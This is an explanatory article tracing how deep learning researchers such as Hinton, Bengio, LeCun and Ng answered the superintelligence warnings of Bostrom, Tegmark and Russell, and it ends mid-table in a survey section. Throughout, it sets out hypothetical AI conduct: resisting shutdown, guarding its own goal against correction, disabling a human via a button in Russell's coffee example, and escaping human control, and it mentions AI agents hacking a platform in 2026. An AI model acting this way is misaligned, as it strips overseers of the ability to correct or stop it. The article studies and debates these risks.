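# Deep learning researchers who dismissed warnings about superintelligence, and those who changed their minds

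## Which books and which researchers are in question?

Between 2014 and 2019, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell each published a popular book arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Many leading deep learning researchers dismissed the argument. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, trains artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In 2023, two of its pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said publicly that they had been wrong to think the danger was distant. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who are about as eminent, still reject the argument as of late 2026. All four are experts in the technology, so ignorance of it doesn't explain either side's view.

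### The argument the books share

The three books differ in tone and emphasis, but one argument runs through all of them. Its central term is superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In plain steps:

1. People may build machines that can do nearly all the mental work a person can do (human-level AI), and then machines that do it far better.
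2. The goals of such a machine may not match what people want.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown, because both help it reach the goal.
4. People who then try to correct or stop the machine would face a more capable opponent, and could lose control for good.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Bostrom explained this to Martin Ford, a futurist and writer on automation, in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018). He said the worry is a system "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want". His usual example is an AI that runs a paperclip factory. While the AI is crude, every improvement to it helps the factory and pleases the owner. Past a certain level of ability, it works out that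 it could make far more paperclips by taking control away from people and turning the whole planet into paperclips. Bostrom calls this a cartoon, but he thinks nearly any other goal could replace paperclips in the example, once one considers what maximising it would mean.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about resources and shutdown. Writers on the subject call gaining resources and avoiding shutdown instrumental goals, which a machine would pursue because they help with almost any other goal. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so even this errand gives it a reason to stay on. Bostrom adds that a machine would have reason to protect the goal itself. Ford asked him why a superintelligent system would not just change its objective, as people do all the time. Bostrom answered that the system would have to judge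 the change by its current goals, and a future in which nothing pursues those goals looks bad by that measure. If he is right, the machine will not correct a mistake in its original goal, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to.

The argument doesn't include a date. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that human-level machines might be years or centuries away, though he expected superintelligence to follow them surprisingly quickly. In 2018 he told Ford that it was still a bit early to involve governments. So a critic who says human-level AI is a hundred years away disputes the need to hurry but doesn't contradict any of the four steps.

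*Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument systematic. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, examines how a superintelligence might come about and how people might control it. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for a broader public and says more about what could happen afterwards. He sketches a dozen futures, from machines that look after people to machines that replace them. All three authors treat the worst outcomes as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

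Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-wrote the leading AI textbook, which more than 1,300 colleges and universities use. He traces the danger to his own field's standard practice of building machines to achieve a fixed objective as well as they can. He proposes instead machines that start out unsure of what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has reason to let a person switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

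### The four researchers

Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the 1960s. Ford names Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as the most prominent of a very small group who kept believing in them from the 1980s onward. Hinton helped introduce backpropagation, which adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its errors. In 2012 his graduate students at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the large technology companies then invested heavily in neural networks. By 2018 he was an emeritus professor at Toronto and a vice president at Google.

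LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory. At Bell Labs he developed convolutional neural networks, a design inspired by the brain's visual cortex, and banks used his system to read handwritten cheques. He joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI research group and was also a professor at New York University. Bengio stayed in Montreal, where he founded the research institute Mila and co-wrote *Deep Learning*, a standard textbook. The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, which Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes as computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize.

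Ng's reputation rests more on building teams and teaching, and he did not share the prize. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning project, and the online education company Coursera. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he built an AI group of several thousand people. He then started several ventures, including deeplearning.ai, which trains deep learning specialists.

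People understandably listened to them, because the researchers who had devised deep learning and put it to work seemed the most likely to notice if it had some dangerous tendency. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had also been right about neural networks when most of their colleagues thought the idea hopeless.

That is not a record of good forecasts, though. Bengio told Ford that he was amazed in 2014 when his own group got a computer to write captions for photographs, which a year earlier he would have said could not be done within the year. A researcher who cannot predict his own laboratory's results a year ahead is a doubtful guide to the next fifty years, whether his forecast is reassuring or alarming.

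Financial interest may also have influenced these answers, since Hinton, LeCun and Ng all held posts at companies with a lot at stake in AI. But it can't fully explain them, because Ford singled out Bengio as the one leading figure who had remained entirely in academia, and Bengio's answer in 2018 was about as dismissive as the rest.

### What Ford asked them

Ford's interviews are the most convenient record of the four researchers' views before 2020. He spoke to 23 people between February and August 2018, including all four as well as Russell and Bostrom, and almost every conversation lasted at least an hour. Staff at Packt Publishing edited the transcripts, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text, so the answers are considered opinions rather than offhand remarks.

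Ford asked everyone about jobs, the path to human-level AI, and risks. Raschka (2020), in *Book Review*, noticed that Ford regularly closed by asking when human-level AI would arrive and whether a superintelligent system might break free. Raschka, himself a machine learning researcher, found worrying about a breakaway system "a bit silly" and thought the abuse of existing technology was a better thing to worry about. He is only one reviewer, but he saw no need to argue the point at length, which may suggest that the opinion was common among practitioners in early 2020.

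Ford also asked his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined. The other 18 gave years from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099, and only four named a year before 2068. Ford points out that most other surveys of the period clustered between 2040 and 2050, so this eminent group had unusually long timelines (a timeline is a person's estimate of when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive). Nearly all the guesses are anonymous, so we can't tell how the four researchers in question answered. Hinton did answer a related question, estimating that a machine that could hold its own in a two-hour conversation was between 10 and 100 years away.

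### Reading a book, judging it and answering the news

The interviews do not show that the four rejected Bostrom's book. Ford asked Bengio about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and mentioned no book. He asked Ng whether a superintelligent system might someday break free of human control, without naming a book or an author. Hinton raised the matter himself while answering a question about timing.

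Only LeCun had to respond to Bostrom by name. He first dismissed the Terminator films, and Ford, who was interviewing him, countered that Bostrom's worry was a badly chosen goal, not an innate urge to take over. LeCun replied that the paperclip story sounded unrealistic. He was responding to Ford's summary of the argument, so we can't tell from his reply whether he had read the book.

A person can read a book and say nothing about it, comment on its argument at second hand, or respond to a famous man's warning in the news, which may have left out the argument. These three acts are easy to confuse. In August 2014, soon after *Superintelligence* appeared, Musk made headlines by agreeing with Bostrom that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many people will have met the idea in that form, without the four steps of the argument. In his introduction, Ford calls Musk's rhetoric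 extreme and points out that Musk was no AI expert. A researcher who dismissed such a headline had not necessarily considered the argument behind it.

*Human Compatible*, one of the three books, came out in 2019, the year after the interviews in Ford's collection, so none of the researchers could have been judging it in their answers, though Bengio did read it later.

### What counts as a dismissal, and what counts as a reversal

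A dismissal here means a public statement that the risk of losing control of AI does not deserve serious attention now, because it is either far off or unreal. All four researchers were concerned about other harms from AI. Bengio and Hinton told Ford that they worried about autonomous weapons and voter manipulation. LeCun named economic disruption and the concentration of power, and Ng thought job loss was the biggest ethical problem in the field.

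To count as having changed their mind, a researcher must have set the risk aside in one dated statement and treated it as serious and near in a later one. The report requires dated statements because memory is poor evidence of what someone used to think. A researcher who said nothing about the risk until 2023 and then warned of it may have been worried all along. Hinton and Bengio qualify because both set the risk aside in print in 2018. Bostrom and Russell do not, because they were already issuing the warnings.

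Dismissals also rest on different objections, and speakers switch between them, sometimes within a single answer. One objection is that the predicted event is impossible. LeCun told Ford this about a "fast takeoff", in which machines go from modest ability to far beyond the human level within weeks or months. He said that friction slows every such process and that exhausted resources eventually halt it.

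Another objection is that superintelligence will not arrive soon. Ng famously compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio took a position between this objection and the previous one. He said the scenarios were incompatible with how researchers were building AI at the time, but allowed that this might change in a few decades.

The remaining objection is that very capable machines are possible but people will be able to control them. LeCun also made this objection, saying that people would train machines to behave much as they bring up children. In October 2026, Ng made a similar argument by comparing AI with aviation. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that nobody controls an aircraft perfectly, but engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

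"Not soon" and "controllable" are worth keeping apart because different evidence bears on them. Fast progress in AI is strong evidence against "not soon" but much weaker evidence against "controllable", which depends on how well engineers can control capable systems. Someone can also believe in control without dismissing the warnings. Russell believes that people can build controllable machines and wrote a book on how to do it. He disagrees with LeCun about whether ordinary engineering will get there or whether the field has to change the way it builds AI.

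By late 2026 the four had settled into two pairs. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reported Hinton's September warning that an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even without a bad actor. This is the argument from instrumental goals. In November Hinton spoke of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Forlini describes LeCun as the only one of the three prizewinners not deeply concerned about the risks of AI, which implies that Bengio shares Hinton's concern.

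LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was equally calm after agents built by OpenAI hacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which he blamed on bad design and poor oversight. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Ng had called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" in a television interview.

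| Researcher | Position before 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not soon; nuclear war and an engineered virus are much bigger threats | A serious threat; AI may derive subgoals that set it against people |
| Yoshua Bengio | Science fiction given current methods, though perhaps not in a few decades | Deeply concerned, by Forlini's account |
| Yann LeCun | No fast takeoff, and people can train machines to behave | Not worried about extinction; better design and oversight would prevent the recent incidents |
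| Andrew Ng | Far too early to work on | Science fiction; the real problems are ones that engineers can solve |

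## What did Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars claim?

Ng claimed that nobody could yet do useful work on preventing a hostile superintelligence, because human-level AI was very far off and would need methods that nobody had invented. He did not say that such a machine was impossible. People usually repeat the comparison as a one-line joke and leave out his reasoning, and Ng drew different conclusions from it on different occasions.

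### The remark from 2015 to 2018

Several famous people had warned about AI in the months before Ng made the comparison. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) lists Musk in October 2014, Hawking in December and Bill Gates in January 2015, all after *Superintelligence* came out. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, published on 2 February, Garling (2015) asked Ng whether he saw AI as a potential threat. Ng replied by email, without mentioning Mars, that fears about "evil killer robots" were overblown. He wrote that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient (able to feel).

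Ng made the comparison later that month in an interview for the news site Fusion, now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. He had given the interview by 27 February, when Siegel (2015) linked to it from the website Robohub in a piece of the same title. The reporter presented Ng's remarks as an answer to Musk and Hawking. Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years people might have colonised the planet and be dying of pollution there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

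Ng spoke at Nvidia's technology conference in San Jose, which ran from 16 to 20 March 2015 (BabelTechReviews, *Nvidia’s GTC 2015 Wrap-Up*, 2015). His talk was meant to separate hype from reality, and its abstract, which insideHPC (2015) published, gave evil killer robots as an example of the hype. Another wording of the Mars remark, quoted in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), probably comes from this talk. In that version, Ng acknowledged that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future" before making the comparison.

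The short form of the comparison dates from the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes Ng as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng added that he did not object to people starting committees to study the matter, but he did not want to sit on one.

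Ng was still using the comparison in 2018, when Ford interviewed him for the Packt Publishing collection. By then he hoped people would colonise Mars within a century, whereas in 2015 he had spoken of hundreds of years. When Ford asked whether he expected human-level AI in his lifetime, Ng said he really didn't know, but thought there was a good chance it would take longer.

None of this shows that Ng had read Bostrom. He doesn't mention Bostrom or *Superintelligence* in the interviews with Garling, Fusion and Ford. He had the chance to hear of the book, though that isn't evidence that he read it. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reports that Gates "highly recommended" it in an interview with the chief executive of Baidu, where Ng worked at the time.

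### The argument in steps

Ng never laid the argument out formally, but the interviews contain all of it:

1. Human-level AI may be hundreds of years away, or even thousands.
2. It will need significantly different algorithms and ideas from the ones researchers have now.
3. So nobody can work productively today on keeping it from turning evil.
4. People should therefore give their attention to nearer problems, above all the loss of jobs.

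Ng drew a stronger conclusion from the comparison on some occasions than on others. In the Fusion interview he mostly explained his own choice of work, and his 2016 remark about committees left other people free to choose differently. He went further in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains*, an undated Quora answer written while he was at Baidu, where he said that fears of "evil killer AI" were already causing policy makers and leaders to misallocate resources to "a phantom". Telling governments that nobody should be spending money on the problem requires much more justification than one engineer's choice of project. To justify it, Ng would have to show that other people's research was pointless too.

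Ng was less certain about the timeline than the comparison suggests. He told Fusion that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said "I don't know" mid-sentence. In an undated Stanford News interview, *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he gave the same range for general intelligence and said nobody saw a clear way to get there. That range was unusual even among the eminent people in Ford's survey, none of whom named a year later than 2200.

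The second step supports the first less well than it seems to. If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had, its arrival depends on when somebody has the idea. Ng admitted on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and that "none of us can predict when there will be one". That is a good reason to be unsure of the date, but not to think it is centuries away.

### The evidence from translation

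Ng supported the second step with an argument about data. He told Fusion that English-to-Chinese translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both languages, more than a person could read in a lifetime. Yet the programs translated far worse than people who had seen a small fraction of that text, and Ng concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm.

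Ng also told Fortune in September 2015 that talk of superintelligence was overblown, partly because existing systems relied on supervised learning, in which people give a program many examples of an input with the right output, such as a photograph and its label, and the program learns to produce the output from the input. He called this a very narrow form of learning. By 2018 he was using coffee mugs as an example, telling Ford that programmers showed a computer thousands of labelled mugs, but no parent has ever pointed out thousands of mugs to a child.

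The gap in quality has largely closed. In 2018 Ng listed translation from English to Chinese among the tasks for which deep learning was "incredibly effective", though he did not compare the programs with human translators. Large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, now translate fluently between the two languages.

Ng was right that people learn differently. Language models are still less efficient, since they are trained on vastly more text than any person reads. But his argument assumes that a machine must learn the way people do to match them, and it doesn't have to. A program that needs a thousand lifetimes of reading to translate well can still do so if somebody gives it that much text.

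Ng also thought AI was missing the ability to learn from unlabelled data. Language models do much of their learning this way, since the next word in a sentence serves as the right answer and nobody has to supply one. Ng was partly right, because the field did need more than labelled examples. But the advance counts against his timeline, because researchers made it within a few years and kept backpropagation, which he had hoped to see replaced by something much better. Language models may still lack something that human-level AI requires, but the need for different ideas did not prevent very fast progress.

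### Evil software and lost jobs

Ng also said he saw no path by which the software he and his colleagues wrote could "turn evil", a claim that doesn't depend on the date. He connected turning evil with sentience and consciousness, and said most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the way to building either.

This doesn't answer Bostrom, because his paperclip factory can be dangerous without malice or feeling. Ng doesn't deserve all the blame for the confusion, since Musk had talked of "summoning the demon" and newspapers often mentioned killer robots. But Ng brought up killer robots himself at least twice. Garling had asked about "a potential threat", and Ford asked about a superintelligent system that breaks free of human control. Ng answered both as if they had asked about evil killer robots, an idea that is easier to dismiss.

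Ng made a better version of the argument in his Quora answer, where he wrote that he saw no realistic path to AI "threatening humanity", which would cover accidents as well as malice. His reason was again that supervised learning needs labelled data and that AI was still very limited. That was a reasonable description of the systems of the day, and few people who worried about superintelligence would have disagreed with it, because they were worried about later systems.

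The Fusion article itself shows that people in the field disagreed about this. Its reporter noted that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

Ng also claimed that job losses were the nearer problem. He told Garling that self-driving vehicles might affect the work of 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States, and he wanted government and business leaders to discuss this seriously. At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or, as he preferred, paying people to study.

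Ng had asked leaders to prepare for drivers losing their jobs, but in 2018 he told Martin Ford that self-driving cars might be several decades away except in carefully mapped areas. His request is hard to square with the Mars remark if the remark meant that distant problems can wait. He could answer that everybody understands what it means for a driver to lose a job and that retraining schemes already exist. That is a fair distinction, but it depends on whether useful work is possible, not on how far away the problem is. The importance of jobs also doesn't show that the danger from superintelligence is small, and a government can employ people to study both.

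### How good is the analogy?

In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Tegmark uses the comparison to represent a school of thought, which he calls "the techno-skeptic position, eloquently articulated by Andrew Ng". The label fits, since Ng mainly doubted that the technology would arrive soon.

Russell argued against Ng's comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arise. If astronomers in 2019 had found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would have proposed waiting until 2068 to start on a solution.

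This objection challenges the inference that a distant problem doesn't need work yet. It holds even if Ng is right about the timeline, provided that a solution takes long enough to develop. But it doesn't answer his claim that there is nothing useful to do. People who see an asteroid coming know roughly what they are dealing with and can start designing a way to deflect it, whereas Ng thought that researchers knew almost nothing about superintelligent machines.

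Russell also objected to the choice of Mars. The comparison sounds funny partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat after landing.

In Russell's version the trouble starts on arrival, and this is the better of the two objections. Overpopulation would build up over generations in an otherwise working colony, so the colonists would see it coming and could limit their numbers. People who land without air have no time to learn from the mistake. Still, Russell assumes that the rocket will get there. Ng told Ford that he saw no specific progress towards human-level AI, and money spent on a goal doesn't prove that anyone is close to it.

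When Ford asked about a fast takeoff, Ng said he did not expect superintelligence to appear in the blink of an eye, just as he did not expect Mars to become overpopulated overnight. He was assuming that there will be a warning, which he had not spelled out in his 2015 remark. With enough warning, waiting can be sensible even if the date is unknown. But the warning period has to be longer than the time needed to find a solution, and Ng did not estimate either.

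### If nobody knows when

In an essay he wrote while studying in Zurich, Rahtz complained that critics wrongly thought the worry depended on human-level AI being imminent. He quoted a 2017 report to the US Department of Defense that called claims of an existential threat uninformed because there were no signs of a revolution in general AI. Rahtz answered that the people who were worried also expected human-level AI to take a long time, but thought the stakes high enough to justify preparing anyway. On that view, someone could accept Ng's first step and still reject his conclusion.

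The case for preparing is stronger if the arrival date of human-level AI is uncertain rather than distant. As a hypothetical example, suppose a solution needs 20 years of research and there is a one in ten chance that human-level AI will arrive between 20 and 40 years from now. For an arrival in that period, researchers would finish in time if they started today but not if they waited 20 years. That chance is reason to start now even though AI will probably take longer, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

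A commenter made much the same point in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the Fusion interview (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"). The commenter summarised the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studied the problem, as the belief that "we should not be confident we have all the time we need". That is a much weaker claim than saying superintelligence is coming soon, and Ng's "I don't know" is no argument against it.

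The best defence of Ng comes from another commenter in the same thread, who thought Ng was right that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and that even people who had looked into it didn't know how. If so, uncertainty about the date is a weak argument against Ng, because the invented calculation assumes that the 20 years of research can begin today.

In 2015, it was a real question whether research on AI safety could begin. By 2019, Russell's answer was to propose machines that are unsure of what people want. He blamed the fixed objective and not any particular algorithm, so such research should remain useful after the algorithms change. Ng could reply that nobody can check this without the future algorithms to test it on. Neither man could settle the matter then. Ng did not need it settled to explain why he preferred to build speech recognition at Baidu, but he did need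 it settled in his favour to tell policy makers that they were chasing a phantom.

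## What other reasons did AI researchers give for dismissing the warnings?

Ng's argument that human-level AI is far off fails if such AI turns out to be near. Yann LeCun's objection doesn't depend on when intelligent machines arrive, because it concerns what goals they would have. Oren Etzioni and Edward Feigenbaum instead asked for evidence that such machines were coming at all. LeCun and Etzioni both still signed a 2015 open letter calling for research on making AI do what people want.

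### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun denied that intelligent machines would want power. In his 2018 interview for the Packt Publishing collection, he told Martin Ford that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence, and joked that American politics supplied plenty of examples. He called human-level AI inevitable, though he said it might take 50 or 100 years.

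LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the full argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published on 26 September 2019:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people assume that the two go together.
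3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no such instincts.
4. An intelligent machine will therefore serve the goals that people set for it, and is unlikely to take over by accident.

LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from animals. Orangutans are highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species do fight over mates, which is why LeCun and Zador linked dominance to testosterone.

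Bostrom would accept the first step, because his paperclip factory example depends on a brilliant machine having a worthless goal. But the fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a machine with no survival instinct can still avoid shutdown to achieve another goal. The article doesn't discuss this possibility, though its elephant example somewhat supports it. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, so dominance is a means to something else they want. Evolution produced this strategy by trial and error, but a machine that plans well might arrive at it by reasoning.

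Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a related objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". LeCun drew the same distinction in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). A search engine, for example, finds pages faster than any person could but doesn't decide what to look for.

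The distinction is sound, but it is reassuring only if people don't build autonomous systems, and such systems would be very useful. Bostrom also doubted that a system without autonomy would be safe. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes him considering a machine that could only answer yes or no. He thought even this machine might contain goal-seeking processes.

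### The argument about the coffee robot

LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, where a commenter named Elliot Olds made an argument the article had left out. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with making money, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly. Russell, Zador and Bengio joined in, and a forum post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves what they wrote.

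Russell restated his coffee example as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will switch the agent off.

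Suppose delivering the coffee earns the agent a reward of 1, and p is the chance that the person switches it off before it delivers. If the agent leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million, and the calculation doesn't include hatred, ambition or a wish to live.

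Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun wrote that he understood the argument and gave five answers:

1. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Only "unbelievably stupid" people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
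4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

Zador added that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate. This is a reasonable criticism of Russell's model, in which the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. If it loses c on average, pressing the button benefits it only when p is greater than c. But retaliation could do little harm to a sufficiently powerful machine, so c would be small. Zador replied that a machine that powerful would have gentler ways to survive, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

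Nobody in the exchange answered LeCun's point that the robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, but people may want to stop the robot before then, and Olds's stock market trader never finishes its task. Russell also didn't answer the virus comparison, which shows that intelligence doesn't make a machine invulnerable, but not that people could stop a dangerous machine in time.

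Bengio took up the idea of a guardian machine. He read Russell as worrying that the guardian would carry weapons and might itself be misaligned. LeCun answered that guardians would be like police with authority only over AI systems. That describes what people would intend the guardian to do, but Russell's complaint was that a machine may not do what its designers intended.

### Who would be stupid enough?

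Most of the exchange was about LeCun's claim that sensible people would build in safeguards. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do so "all the time", citing social media programs that select content to maximise clicks. Richard Mallah added that designers could not list every exception in advance, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough.

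LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since the company had seen bad side effects and acted against them.

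LeCun and Russell were both right about Facebook. Its engineers were not stupid, so the case counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people choose bad objectives. It also supports his claim that people can correct a bad objective after noticing the harm. But Facebook's software had no way to stop its engineers, unlike the robot in Russell's example, which has a button that stops the human.

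LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. He thought that he and Russell disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could change. The most important point he passed over was Bostrom's argument that a powerful machine would protect its current objective. LeCun never explained why such a machine would let people change it.

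Bengio pressed LeCun on a similar point, writing that future systems might outwit people's attempts to set their objectives, though probably not in the near future. LeCun suggested that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to detect them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a network against a fixed judge doesn't work. LeCun did not respond to that.

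LeCun made a stronger point when he said that essentially none of the systems of 2019 was autonomous. People trained them in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, and until somebody did, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell's mathematics describes an agent that plans to maximise a fixed reward, and it was an open question whether trained neural networks would ever behave like that.

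Russell thought people could see the trouble with giving a future machine a fixed objective without knowing how the machine would work. LeCun's point also holds only for a time, since it is a version of "not soon". AI agents now act on the internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He wrote that nobody designed it, but fossil-fuel companies pursued profit and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. The example works only if climate change threatens human survival, and Russell said only that many people argue it does or nearly does. LeCun did not address the example.

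### Bengio in the middle

Bengio summarised both sides and took a position between them. He wrote that the question was whether people could handle misalignment. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not.

That figure was Bengio's guess at their attitude, not a calculated estimate. But people who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do. With the 2019 population of roughly 7.7 billion, a one in a thousand chance of extinction amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths, so someone who is almost certain that engineers will solve the problem could still want to spend a great deal on it.

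Bengio agreed with LeCun that none of this resembled the Terminator films and that such machines were "not for tomorrow". He agreed with Russell that it was hard to deny the possibility completely, and he liked Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about what people want. He thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". He also worried that a single stupid or greedy person might release a dangerous AI system, even if it was not superintelligent.

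In his last comment, Bengio challenged LeCun's reliance on correcting mistakes. LeCun had compared AI with early jetliners, some of which lost their wings before engineers learned to build them properly. Bengio answered that misaligned objectives do more damage as the systems pursuing them gain power, and that this leaves less time to react. The jetliner comparison holds only if people survive each accident and can learn from it. LeCun's analogy in the Ford interview, that worrying about control was like worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine, has the same weakness. Nobody had shown that controlling a superintelligence is simpler than building one, in the way that brakes are simpler than engines.

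In 2018 Bengio told Ford that the scenarios were incompatible with how researchers were building AI. A year later he still thought the danger was distant, but he wanted research on it and perhaps public policies. Since he had stopped dismissing the subject by then, his change of mind in 2023 was smaller than it seems from the 2018 interview alone.

### "Show me the evidence"

Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian in 2015 that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Etzioni conceded that the field would one day have to face the questions Bostrom raised. He had written a short paper on them decades earlier and concluded that the problem was too distant to think about productively. He said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason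 why it shouldn't happen within a million. He accepted that he could be wrong but, as a scientist, wanted to see the evidence.

Etzioni can fairly ask for evidence from anyone who says that superintelligence is near. It is less clear what evidence of the danger itself would satisfy him, because the most direct evidence would be a dangerous machine, and by then it might be too late to prepare. At an earlier meeting of AI researchers, David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, had taken the view that the claim that there is nothing to worry about needs evidence too. He was uncomfortable saying that "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years".

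Russell answered the sceptics with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered how much energy atoms hold, called the idea of using that energy "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A decade later, the atomic bomb relied on that reaction.

Khatchadourian found a similar case in AI. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before computers could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs.

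Both stories show that an expert can say "not for decades" and be wrong almost at once. But people remember them because the experts were wrong, and Khatchadourian notes that the history of science is also full of unfulfilled promises. The stories are a reason to be uncertain about the date, not to expect an early one. Russell also said that, as far as he knew, no one had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Etzioni could have objected that this asks sceptics to prove a negative.

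### What Etzioni's poll measured

Etzioni then collected evidence himself with an anonymous survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The AAAI elects fellows for significant and sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

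| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
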